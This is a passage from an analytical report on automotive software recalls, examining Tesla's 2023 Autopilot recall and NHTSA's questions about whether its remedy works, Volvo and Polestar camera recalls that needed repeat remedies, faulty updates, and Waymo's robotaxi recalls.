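The gains are limited by the number of recalls that software can fix at all. NHTSA does not publish that share in its annual totals, so the estimates come from trade trackers. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026) gives the following figures, which run to early April for 2026:

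| Year | All recalls | Software recalls | Software share of recalls | Software share of vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,094 | 110 | 10% | 15% |
| 2022 | 1,051 | 120 | 11% | 32% |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 154 | 15% | 16% |
| 2024 | 1,073 | 186 | 17% | 42% |
| 2025 | 997 | 202 | 20% | 40% |
| 2026 (to April) | 240 | 43 | 18% | 54% |

The tracker's totals look sound. Its 2023 count of 1,000 recalls and 39.8 million vehicles matches NHTSA's. Its classification of software recalls is less reliable. It counts as software a Nissan recall for gears that may break in an electronic throttle, which sounds at least partly mechanical. According to the article, every recall in the first quarter of 2026 was related to software, but its own table lists 43 software recalls among 240.

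AutoSoftToday found an over-the-air remedy in only 15 of 39 software recalls in the first quarter of 2026. Those 15 were about 6% of all recalls but covered 5.8 million vehicles, or roughly 44% of those recalled. Some others it classifies as software require a dealer visit, including two Toyota campaigns for rearview-camera faults that together covered more than 300,000 vehicles.

Most of those vehicles were in a single Ford recall of 4.4 million trucks and SUVs for faulty trailer lights and brakes. Without it, the over-the-air share of recalled vehicles falls to about 16%. The *Q1 2026 Recall Report* (2026) from BizzyCar, which sells recall services, similarly puts that share at an average of 15% in recent years and nearly 50% in the first quarter of 2026, and attributes the rise to the same Ford recall. So 15% is a better guide to an ordinary year than 44%, at least for now.

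The Ford recall will also be a better test of over-the-air remedies than anything available so far, because it is larger than any of the Tesla recalls above and Ford's vehicles vary more than Tesla's in age, equipment and connectivity.

Manufacturers differ greatly in how much they use over-the-air updates to fix recalled vehicles. Carscoops reports that Tesla resolved 99.2% of its 2024 recalls this way, while Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, used over-the-air updates in only one of 72. Tesla's figure seems to be the share of recalled vehicles for which it offered an over-the-air remedy, because it matches the share that needed no physical repair in CarDealershipGuy News's figures for the same year. It does not measure how many of those vehicles installed the update, so it is not a completion rate.

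Manufacturers recalled 31.3 million vehicles nationwide in 2025, counting a vehicle once for each recall. If all of them had needed a dealer visit and dealers had repaired 62%, roughly 11.9 million would have remained unrepaired. If 15% of the recalled vehicles had instead received an over-the-air remedy with a 99% completion rate, about 10.2 million would have remained unrepaired, or 1.7 million fewer. The real gain is probably closer to 700,000, because the cars that can receive updates are mostly new and dealers would have repaired perhaps 84% of them anyway.

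If manufacturers had sent all of 2025's software remedies over the air, including those that needed a dealer, about 7.3 million vehicles would still have been unrepaired at the same completion rates. Almost all of them would have been in recalls for physical faults. An update can't replace an air bag inflator or reattach trim, and many of the cars that need such repairs are old, with owners who are the hardest to reach.

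## Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the remedy over the air, and within about two years 98.8% of the cars had installed it. But four months after the first cars received the update, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it worked. A completion rate measures a remedy's reach, which is the share of affected cars that have installed it, but not its effectiveness, which is how far it removes the fault in those cars.

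### NHTSA's investigation

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they make up a Level 2 system on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, meaning the car steers, accelerates and brakes but the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, but drivers could also turn it on elsewhere.

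NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving parked emergency vehicles. In June 2022, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, the stage that typically comes before a recall. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, the Office of Defects Investigation reviewed 956 reported crashes. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. Seventy-five of the excluded crashes involved Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's more ambitious system.

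The remaining 467 crashes were of three types:

- **Frontal (211 crashes):** the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- **Loss of grip (145):** the car slid out of its lane, usually on a wet road.
- **Unintended override (111):** the driver turned the wheel far enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without realizing it, and the car left the road.

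All 13 fatal crashes were frontal, and they killed 14 people.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) provides the best evidence that drivers were not paying attention. The agency could estimate how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 mph covers more than 500 feet in five seconds, which is usually enough to stop on a dry road, even allowing for the driver's reaction time. In 82% of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA had data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

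In one fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for driver engagement. This is central to NHTSA's case because it means the checks were too easy to pass, not just that some drivers ignored them.

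NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a permissive system. The other systems it tested let drivers adjust the steering by hand and then resumed lane centering automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from steering. NHTSA criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

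The investigation did not establish how often cars on Autopilot crash per mile. Tesla learns of a crash automatically only when the car has a working cellular connection, and mostly when an air bag or similar device goes off. Only 18% of crashes reported to police in 2021 involved an air bag deployment. Most other manufacturers rely on customers to report crashes, so comparing crash counts across manufacturers could make Tesla look worse than it is. NHTSA relied instead on the circumstances of each crash, which show that attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes, but not whether the same drivers would have crashed more or less often without Autopilot.

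### Tesla's filing

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in a series of meetings from October 16 to December 4, 2023. The two also discussed a voluntary recall and Tesla's proposed over-the-air changes. Tesla decided on December 5 to recall the cars and filed its Part 573 report on December 12, the last of the five working days allowed.

Tesla stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. Both sides had something to gain from settling. If Tesla had refused, NHTSA would have had to use its slower process for ordering a recall, and Tesla could have fought the order. But settling meant that Tesla designed the remedy for a defect it had not fully accepted.

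In its filing, Tesla described the defect narrowly, writing that in certain circumstances the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA later stated that its own analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion. The two did agree on this description of the defect, but Tesla did not accept the agency's reasoning.

The recall covered Model S, Model X, Model 3 and Model Y cars built through December 7, 2023, including Model S cars from as early as 2012. Tesla estimated that 100% of them had the defect, since all had the same kind of controls. It had found only nine warranty claims that might be related. The number of claims is a poor measure of the danger, because a driver who stops watching the road has no broken part to claim for.

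### The five parts of the remedy

NHTSA (2024) listed the five parts in a letter to Tesla on May 6, 2024:

| Problem | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realize that Autosteer has switched off | Option to turn on Autopilot with a single pull of the control | Off by default in cars already on the road |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as signals | Autosteer still works off the highway |
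| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it turns on | Tesla later changed the settings |
| Drivers stop paying attention | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements | The number depends on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the center screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The single-pull option addresses the unintended-override crashes. Under the older setting, the driver pulled twice to turn on Autopilot. If the driver then turned the wheel too far, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering it. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. With the single-pull option on, the same movement switches off both features, and the car slows noticeably, which alerts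 the driver to take over.

All five changes are meant to influence the driver, and none improves the car's ability to detect a truck or a wet road. Tesla chose not to block Autosteer outside the highways it was intended for, which would have eliminated its use elsewhere. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla stressed that neither the recall nor the remedy disabled Autosteer.

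### How many cars received it

Tesla began sending the update on or shortly after December 12, 2023, to cars that had both a cabin camera and version 3 or 4 of its Autopilot computer. Cars with older computers, and those with version 3 but no cabin camera, had to wait for a later release. The first release, version 2023.44.30, had a fault that could blank the rearview camera in some cars, and Tesla issued a separate recall to address it, according to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA Campaign #24V035000*.

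The official count began on February 10, 2024, when Tesla started notifying owners. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives the number of cars remedied in each of the eight quarters, from which the completion rates follow:

| Quarter | Cars remedied | Completion rate | Cars not remedied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (early 2024) | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| 2nd | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
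| 3rd | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| 4th | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| 5th | 1,998,849 | 98.4% | 32,371 |
| 6th | 2,002,587 | 98.6% | 28,633 |
| 7th | 2,005,634 | 98.7% | 25,586 |
| 8th (late 2025) | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

The fifth-quarter rate of 98.4% is close to those of Tesla's window and hood recalls. About 160,000 cars received the remedy in the second and third quarters. Many of these may have been the cars with older hardware, but Tesla's reports do not break down the total by hardware version. Tesla again deducted no cars from the total, so some of the last 23,728 may no longer exist.

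The 98.8% completion rate is for the whole recall, and some of the five changes reached far fewer cars. Model S and Model X cars count as remedied even though they did not get the larger alerts. A car also counts as remedied if its driver never turned on the single-pull option or later turned it off.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the date it sent the remedy to each car and the date the car installed it. With both dates, the agency could check Tesla's count car by car.

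### Why NHTSA questioned the remedy

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed EA22-002 and opened a recall query, RQ24009. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) for the new investigation cites crashes in cars that already had the remedy, NHTSA's own early tests, the fact that part of the remedy was optional and reversible, and other updates that Tesla had released outside the recall.

It had identified 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. They were of the same three types as before, in almost exactly the same proportions:

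| Crash type | Before the recall | Share | With the remedy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | 45% | 9 | 45% |
| Loss of grip | 145 | 31% | 6 | 30% |
| Unintended override | 111 | 24% | 5 | 25% |

Frontal crashes did not become a smaller share of the total after the remedy. Their share should have fallen if the remedy had made drivers much more attentive but done nothing about wet roads. However, 20 crashes are too few to rule out a moderate change, and the proportions would also have stayed the same if the remedy had reduced all three types equally.

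The five override crashes are more informative. NHTSA defines an override crash as one in which Autosteer switches off while cruise control stays on. With the single-pull option turned on, an override switches off both. Tesla had installed this remedy in all five cars, but unless it malfunctioned, it must have been turned off.

NHTSA also found in tests that drivers could change this setting while driving. The agency asked Tesla to explain why it had left the option off in cars already on the road, and to report the number of cars with it on for each week. A remedy for mode confusion that drivers have to find in a menu will miss those who do not know they are at risk, though Tesla may have worried that changing a control owners had used for years would confuse them.

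### The test with the camera covered

Tesla's newer cars have a cabin camera that helps the system check whether the driver is paying attention. NHTSA's Vehicle Research and Test Center covered the camera and compared cars with and without the remedy. It found no difference in when the driver warnings began.

This suggests that a driver could avoid at least some of the stricter monitoring by covering the camera. The remedy may also do less in cars that have no camera, though NHTSA did not report testing any. Many of the drivers in the earlier crashes had passed the old checks. If the warnings start at the same point as before, a driver who could pass those checks while distracted can probably pass the new ones too.

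The test was preliminary, and NHTSA's letter describes it in one sentence. The agency did not report how the warnings differed with the camera uncovered, as it presumably is for most drivers. The test also measured only when warnings began, so larger text could still make them easier to notice and the threat of a suspension could still make drivers respond.

### What 20 crashes cannot show

A count of crashes does not show whether a remedy works unless it is compared with the distance driven:

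**crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven with Autopilot on**

The 20 later crashes could mean that the remedy failed or that it worked very well, depending on how many miles cars drove on Autopilot. If cars on Autopilot had one crash of these types every 10 million miles before the recall, 20 crashes over 100 million miles would mean the rate had doubled to one every 5 million. Over a billion miles, they would mean it had fallen by 80%, to one every 50 million.

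From August 2022 to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these three types, or about 18 a month. At that rate, about 80 would have occurred in the four and a half months between the first release of the remedy and the opening of the query. But many cars did not have the remedy for much of that time. If cars installed it at a steady pace until the end of March, about half had it on an average day. By this rough estimate, about 40 crashes would have occurred in remedied cars if the remedy had no effect, compared with the 20 that NHTSA found.

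This is weak evidence that the remedy halved the number of crashes. NHTSA called its analysis preliminary, and reports of some crashes may not have arrived yet. Chance also affects the count, and 20 crashes is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 12 to 31. Drivers may also have used Autopilot less, for example by switching to Full Self-Driving during one of Tesla's free trials.

None of the 20 crashes caused a reported injury or death, but this is weak evidence that the remedy made crashes less severe. Before the recall, 13 of 467 crashes (about 2.8%) were fatal. If the risk had not changed, 20 crashes would include no fatal ones about 57% of the time.

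NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles that its cars had driven with Autopilot on, by month from January 2021 and by week after December 12, 2023, with the weekly figures split between cars that had the remedy and cars that did not. With these figures, NHTSA could compare the same fleet before and after the recall, and remedied with unremedied cars in the same week.

Comparing cars with and without the remedy in the same week removes the effects of weather and season, but the cars that got the remedy first had newer computers and cabin cameras, so they may have crashed at a different rate anyway. NHTSA asked for the mileage by model and hardware version, which would let it compare similar cars. Even then, owners who install updates quickly may drive differently from those who don't. Tesla could have avoided these differences by sending the remedy to a random group of cars first, but that would have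 left the other drivers with the defect for longer.

### Changes after the recall

Tesla released the third part of the remedy, closer monitoring after a driver turns on Autopilot, and later changed the monitoring's sensitivity and the period it covered. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and did not state whether the change made the monitoring stricter or more lenient.

A manufacturer can alter a software remedy in every car overnight, which it cannot do with a replaced air bag inflator, and the completion rate will not change even if the new version works less well. Tesla could also have been improving the monitoring, for instance by removing false alarms that taught drivers to ignore it, but the quarterly reports would look the same in either case.

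Tesla had also released at least two updates outside the recall that related to problems covered by NHTSA's investigation. One was meant to reduce hydroplaning crashes, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both issues with Tesla before the recall. It asked why Tesla had left the updates out and whether the company intended to file a recall for them, much as the agency had asked in 2021 about the update to detect emergency lights.

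These updates also make the recall's effect harder to measure. A fall in wet-road crashes in 2024 might result from the hydroplaning update, which was not part of the remedy.

### Reach and effectiveness together

If cars with and without the remedy are otherwise equally likely to crash, the effect of a recall on the whole fleet is approximately:

**share of crashes prevented = reach × effectiveness**

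Suppose the Autopilot remedy prevents 20% of the relevant crashes in cars that have it. Because it reached 98.8% of cars, it would prevent 19.8% of those crashes across the fleet. A dealer remedy that reached only 62% of cars but prevented 90% of the crashes in them would prevent 55.8% across the fleet, almost three times as many. Installing the Autopilot remedy in every remaining car would add only 0.2 percentage points to its total, while doubling its effectiveness would add nearly 20.

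These effectiveness figures are invented, because nobody has published a real one. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had predicted the effectiveness of parts of the remedy and whether it had tested them with human participants. In ordinary recalls, a manufacturer can often assume that a new part works if it passes a bench test, but a remedy that depends on changing how people behave needs evidence of how people respond to it.

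### Tesla's position and its critics

Tesla argues that the driver is responsible. It wrote in the recall filing that anyone using Autosteer is the operator of the vehicle and must keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road and intervene when necessary. It told owners that their cars were safe to drive, though a driver who misused the feature might face a higher risk of a collision. On this view, Autopilot worked as Tesla designed it, and the new alerts only "further encourage" drivers to meet responsibilities they already had.

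NHTSA holds that a manufacturer must design for the mistakes it can expect drivers to make. Drivers tend to stop watching the road when a system steers well for long periods, so the manufacturer has to counteract that. The agency concluded that Autopilot left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of it and what it could do, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. The comparison with other manufacturers supports NHTSA's position because it shows that stronger checks were feasible. Tesla could best reply with data showing that its drivers crash less often per mile than drivers of similar cars on similar roads, but the gaps in its crash data make that hard to show.

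Tesla has published crash rates for Autopilot, but NHTSA notes that they typically include only crashes in which an air bag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device deployed. In a 2026 letter mostly about Full Self-Driving, Senator Markey's office also questioned the data behind Tesla's claim of "85% less crashes."

Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving safety, argued that NHTSA's letter showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes him accusing Tesla of attempting "the least possible remedy" to see what the agency would accept. The letter supports the view that the remedy was modest, since the most direct fix was optional. But when Koopman spoke, NHTSA had only asked questions and had not concluded that the remedy had failed.

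Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor who studies automated vehicles, saw the letter as a response to lawmakers who thought NHTSA had done too little. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024), she said that the government's feedback loop was clunky but working. According to the same report, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every job that involved evaluating human behavior and say whether it still existed.

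### The query and Autopilot since 2024

NHTSA probably still had RQ24009, its query on the Autopilot recall, open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. No closing record or news of a closure has come to light, though this does not confirm that the query was still open. NHTSA does publish such records, and its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) shows that in May 2026 it closed another recall query, opened two months before the Autopilot one. The agency has published concerns about the Autopilot remedy but, as far as is known, no finding on whether it works.

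Tesla has stopped selling Autopilot on new cars in North America. New cars come with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, and buyers in the United States and Canada who want Autosteer must pay $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to CBT News.

The recall query does not seem to be why Tesla removed Autosteer from new cars. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and so avoided a suspension of its licenses, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* links the removal of Autosteer to that ruling. Auto Connected Car News' *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) argues that Tesla also used the ruling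 as cover for moving customers to subscriptions. The state objected to the name, which NHTSA had criticized in 2024, but did not require Tesla to remove the feature.

The change applies only to new cars, so drivers of the recalled cars keep Autosteer and still depend on the 2023 remedy. NHTSA's eventual conclusions about that remedy will still matter to them.

The recall query excludes the system that provides Autosteer to new buyers who pay for it. NHTSA is investigating Full Self-Driving separately. In March 2026, the agency began an engineering analysis of whether Full Self-Driving can detect that its view of the road has deteriorated and warn the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

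NHTSA sometimes accepts over-the-air fixes without a recall. In April 2026, it closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely around parking lots. Tesla had released several updates to help the cars detect obstacles and blocked cameras. The agency decided that no further action was needed because of the fixes and because the crashes were rare and low in severity, but it did not rule out a defect. The known crashes had caused only minor property damage, so an imperfect fix would do much less harm there than in Autopilot.

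## Repairs that reach the car but fail or cause new defects

A software remedy can reach a car and still leave the fault in place, as NHTSA suspects Tesla's 2023 Autopilot remedy did. The manufacturer may conclude that the remedy failed and issue a repeat recall to replace it. An update may also introduce a new fault in every car that installs it. In all three cases, the car counts as remedied in the completion rate.

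### Volvo's two camera recalls

US safety standards require a car to show the view behind it when the driver shifts into reverse. In April 2025, Volvo recalled 413,151 cars from model years 2021 to 2025 because the screen could show the message "Camera is temporarily not available" instead. Volvo had received its first report of the problem four years earlier, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-282* (2025). Volvo concluded that the software could set a fault code under certain conditions, after which the camera image might stay off for the rest of the drive, and its remedy was new software.

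Volvo began notifying owners on June 27, 2025, and the counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026) rose quickly:

| End of quarter | Cars counted as remedied | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 135,417 | 32.8% |
| September 2025 | 365,833 | 88.7% |
| December 2025 | 381,641 | 92.6% |

Ten days after it began notifying owners, Volvo opened a new technical investigation into customer complaints about the camera. It finished on December 19 and filed a second recall, 25V-908, four days later. The new recall covers the same 413,151 cars, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2026) states that cars repaired under the first recall need the new remedy too. This time Volvo gave three causes: a failure to render the image, the way the camera link was set up, and the performance of the software system.

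AutoSoftToday's tracker lists the first recall as 92.56% complete when the second replaced it and the count restarted at zero. The quarterly report gives the same percentage, but for the end of December, about a week after Volvo filed the new recall. The latest report on file when Volvo filed it showed 88.7%.

NHTSA's percentage counts cars whose owners cannot be found as part of the total. Volvo reported 25,416 cars as unreachable because letters to their owners could not be delivered. The 92.56% figure excludes only the 822 cars that had been scrapped, stolen or exported. Excluding the unreachable cars as well would raise it to 98.6%.

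About 246,000 cars, nearly two-thirds of those Volvo counted as remedied, got the first remedy after June. Volvo was already investigating new complaints when almost all of these cars received it. The filing does not show how many of the complaints came from cars with the first remedy. If many did, NHTSA's completion figures were improving while Volvo was accumulating evidence against the remedy.

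Owners then had to wait again for a repair. Volvo's *Safety Recall Notice* (2026), dated March 2, scheduled the new software, version 5.0.5, by model year. The newest cars could get it over the air from March 9, and those from 2021 and 2022 from March 30. Nobody could get a repair for the first 11 weeks of the new recall, and owners of the oldest cars had to wait about 14.

AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* states that every car repaired under the first recall needed a second dealer visit. Volvo's letter contradicts this, since owners who accept the over-the-air update need not visit a dealer. The new recall had a completion rate of 79.35% by May 2026, according to *Rearview camera image may not display/fmvss 111*, a repost of NHTSA data. An over-the-air remedy makes a second recall much less of a burden, but drivers had still spent months believing that their cameras worked.

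The completion rate for the replaced recall has kept rising, and a page of the same title for that recall lists it as 94.93%. Volvo may be counting cars that install the new software under both recalls, or it may still be receiving late reports of the old repair. Either way, someone who looked up only the first recall would think it was one of the more successful campaigns of 2025.

### Polestar's three attempts

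Polestar, an electric-car maker whose camera software comes from Volvo, has recalled the Polestar 2 three times for a similar fault. The quarterly counts come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V477* (2025) and *Recall Quarterly Report 25V280* (2026).

| Recall | Filed | Cars | Counted as remedied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24V-477 | June 2024 | 25,825 | 23,713 (91.9%) in March 2025; 25,825 (100%) in June 2025 |
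| 25V-280 | April 2025 | 27,816 | 24,700 (88.8%) in March 2026 |
| 25V-615 | September 2025 | 27,816 | New software planned for April 2026 |

Polestar sent owners the first recall notice on August 9, 2024. Six days later, NHTSA asked the company about five owner complaints and whether the recall applied to them. In February 2025, the agency asked about 13 more. In April, Polestar told the agency it would update the remedy.

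The second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-280* (2025), has the clearest technical account of why the camera failed. According to the filing, the parking camera and the computer that runs the center screen could lose synchronization with each other, and so could the computer's video receiver. The car had been switching the high-speed link between the camera and the computer on and off as needed. The second remedy kept the link on all the time and made the computer reset its video receiver after a synchronization error, instead of only displaying an error message as the old software had.

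Polestar found another fault while preparing that remedy, and the same recall covered it. In 9,495 of the cars, if the driver shifted into reverse a second time without exceeding 10 mph in between, the screen showed a 360-degree view instead of the rear image that the standard requires.

The second remedy did not work either. In July 2025, a month after Polestar released it, NHTSA sent the company a formal information request about the camera and the effectiveness of the recall. On September 8, Polestar decided that both remedies had been ineffective, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V615* (2026). It planned to release a third version over the air in the week of April 20, 2026, more than five years after the first customer complaint. The filing's entry for the cause states only that further analysis had shown the earlier remedy to be insufficient, so it gives no reason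 to expect the third version to do better.

The final count for Polestar's first recall cannot reflect actual repairs. In March 2025, the company listed 12 cars as scrapped, stolen or exported and 724 as unreachable. One quarter later, with the second recall under way, it listed none in either category and reported every car as remedied. Polestar may have closed the old recall by moving all its cars to the new one, but the public record still shows a 100% completion rate for a remedy the company calls ineffective.

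Polestar counted another 1,958 cars as remedied under the second recall between the end of September 2025 and March 2026, after it had decided that the remedy did not work. The update may still have helped some of these cars, but they would eventually need another one.

Owners' complaints did more than the quarterly reports to expose the failure. Polestar listed technical reports on only five cars for the third recall, while NHTSA had raised 18 complaints by February 2025. Volvo could have learned from this, because its software division supplied both companies and owners were already complaining about the first Polestar remedy eight months before Volvo filed its first camera recall. The filings do not show whether the two companies shared code for the remedy.

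### How often software remedies need replacing

In the best available tally, Todd Warren, an adviser at the consultancy Envorso who writes for AutoSoftToday, counts 31 repeats among 232 software recalls in 2025, or 13.4%. AutoSoftToday found nearly the same share in the first quarter of 2026, when five of 39 software recalls were repeats.

AutoSoftToday's figures for 2025 are inconsistent. Its later article gives 202 software recalls instead of 232, and the first article attributes 45 repeat recalls to Ford alone, more than the total it gives for the whole industry. Envorso also has a commercial interest, since it sells help with software quality. A reasonable rough estimate is that one in eight new software recalls corrects an earlier one. This is not the chance that a given remedy will fail, because some remedies from 2025 may prove faulty later.

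Warren classifies 42% of the repeats as software that missed the root cause and 15% as faults that also needed a hardware repair. His main example of a fault needing both is a Ford recall for fuel injectors that could crack, leak and cause a fire. Ford began with software alone in recall 22V859, which reached an eighth-quarter completion rate of 86.2%. By Warren's account, it took four more recalls, the last covering 694,271 vehicles, before Ford added replacement parts. Software is quick and cheap to distribute, so a manufacturer has an incentive to try it first even when the hardware is faulty.

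### Updates that carry a new fault

A failed remedy leaves a car roughly as dangerous as it was, but an update with a new fault can make a sound car worse. Manufacturers have noticed some of these faults within hours and others only after years:

| Update | New fault | Time before the manufacturer acted |
|---|---|---|
| Rivian 2023.42 | Screen failure | About two hours |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3 | False braking | Less than a day |
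| Tesla 2023.44.30 | Blank rearview camera | About two weeks |
| Tesla 2021.36 | Doors could unlatch in a crash | About two years |

Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, to a limited group of early-access drivers. Reports of false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking arrived the next morning, and Tesla took action within hours, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). Elon Musk wrote that the company was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily." According to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* (2021), a communication fault made the networks that process camera video run inconsistently. As a result, the car could misjudge an object's speed when other vehicles were nearby and brake unnecessarily.

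The fault was dangerous because sudden braking at highway speed can cause a rear-end crash. Few cars had the beta, so the recall was small. Electrek (2021) reports that it covered 11,704 vehicles, a figure that later rose to 11,728. Tesla eventually remedied all of them.

On November 13, 2023, Rivian, which makes electric trucks and SUVs, sent out software update 2023.42, which damaged the system that runs the vehicles' screens. The company found the problem within two hours and cancelled the update, according to a filing that NHTSA (2023) published. By then, 1,463 vehicles had installed it. Rivian told owners that the defroster controls might have been unavailable while they were driving, which could reduce their view through the windshield.

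Rivian's software chief, Wassim Bensaid, blamed a "fat finger" for the release of the wrong build of the update, with the wrong security certificates (digital credentials that systems use to decide what to trust), in a statement carried by Electrek. The correct build had gone through several rounds of beta testing. Rivian at first warned that some vehicles might need a physical repair, but 404 Media later corrected its report to state that none was necessary. Rivian sent the fix over the air and promised to review its quality checks, according to Green Car Reports.

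The blank Tesla cameras are the largest of these cases, involving 199,575 cars. The software update that introduced the defect, version 2023.44.30, also carried the Autopilot recall remedy, according to the release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Update 2023.44.30* (2023). The update included a revised driver for the I2C bus, a simple connection that chips use to exchange data. Tesla had revised the driver to correct minor read errors, but the change could stop the rearview camera from starting.

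The Autopilot changes did not cause the camera fault. Both were in the same package because manufacturers often combine unrelated changes in one release. An owner who installed the package to get a safety remedy could not refuse the other changes.

The fault affected only certain 2023 Model S, X and Y cars with the newest version of Tesla's driving computer, 4.0. The sequence in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-035* (2024) is:

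1. On December 26, 2023, Tesla began receiving reports of blank camera screens.
2. On December 27, it began a review in which it examined data from affected cars and linked the failures to the driver.
3. On December 28, it sent a small group of cars an update that reversed the change.
4. On January 3, 2024, it began sending that update to all the affected cars.
5. On January 12, it decided to file a recall.

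According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V-035* (2025), Tesla had remedied 99.5% of the cars by the end of March and 99.9% by the end of the year. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault.

In December 2023, version 2023.44.30 also restored the door lockout function, which keeps the doors latched in a crash. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Door Lockout Functionality*, release 2021.36 had omitted it from newer Model S and Model X cars. The Full Self-Driving Beta that braked for no reason was version 2021.36.5.2, which, judging by its number, belongs to the same series. Drivers reported the false braking overnight, but they could not have noticed the missing lockout unless they crashed.

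Some new faults are deliberate. In October 2020, Tesla released an update that let beta cars pass some stop signs without stopping completely, a feature called "rolling stop". After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed in January 2022 to disable the feature, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). Testing would not have caught this, because the software did what Tesla intended.

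### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, controls every car that runs its software. It has no owners to persuade or addresses to trace, and it can keep a car at the depot until the update is in place. Its recalls therefore come close to a test of effectiveness alone, since reach can be 100%. Waymo recalled its driving software at least four times from 2024 to 2025:

| Date | Cars | Fault |
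|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a towed vehicle |
| June 2024 | 672 | Could hit poles and similar objects |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Could pass a stopped school bus |

The first recall followed two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023, when two Waymo cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same rare mistake so close together, but cars running identical software tend to, so a software fault affects the whole fleet. Shared software also makes repair easier, and Waymo had updated every car before it filed the recall.

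Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a repair can reach every car without fixing the defect. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Austin's school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses in late 2025. Waymo had installed new software in its cars by November 17 and filed the recall in December. The district reported further violations after the update, into January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

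The update had therefore reached the fleet without fixing the fault, though it may have made violations less frequent. To find out, an investigator would need to know how often Waymo cars encountered a stopped school bus before and after the update, just as NHTSA needs miles driven to judge the Autopilot remedy. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating near its schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was solved. A company that runs its own fleet can do that, but a carmaker can only advise its customers not to drive.

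### What limits the damage

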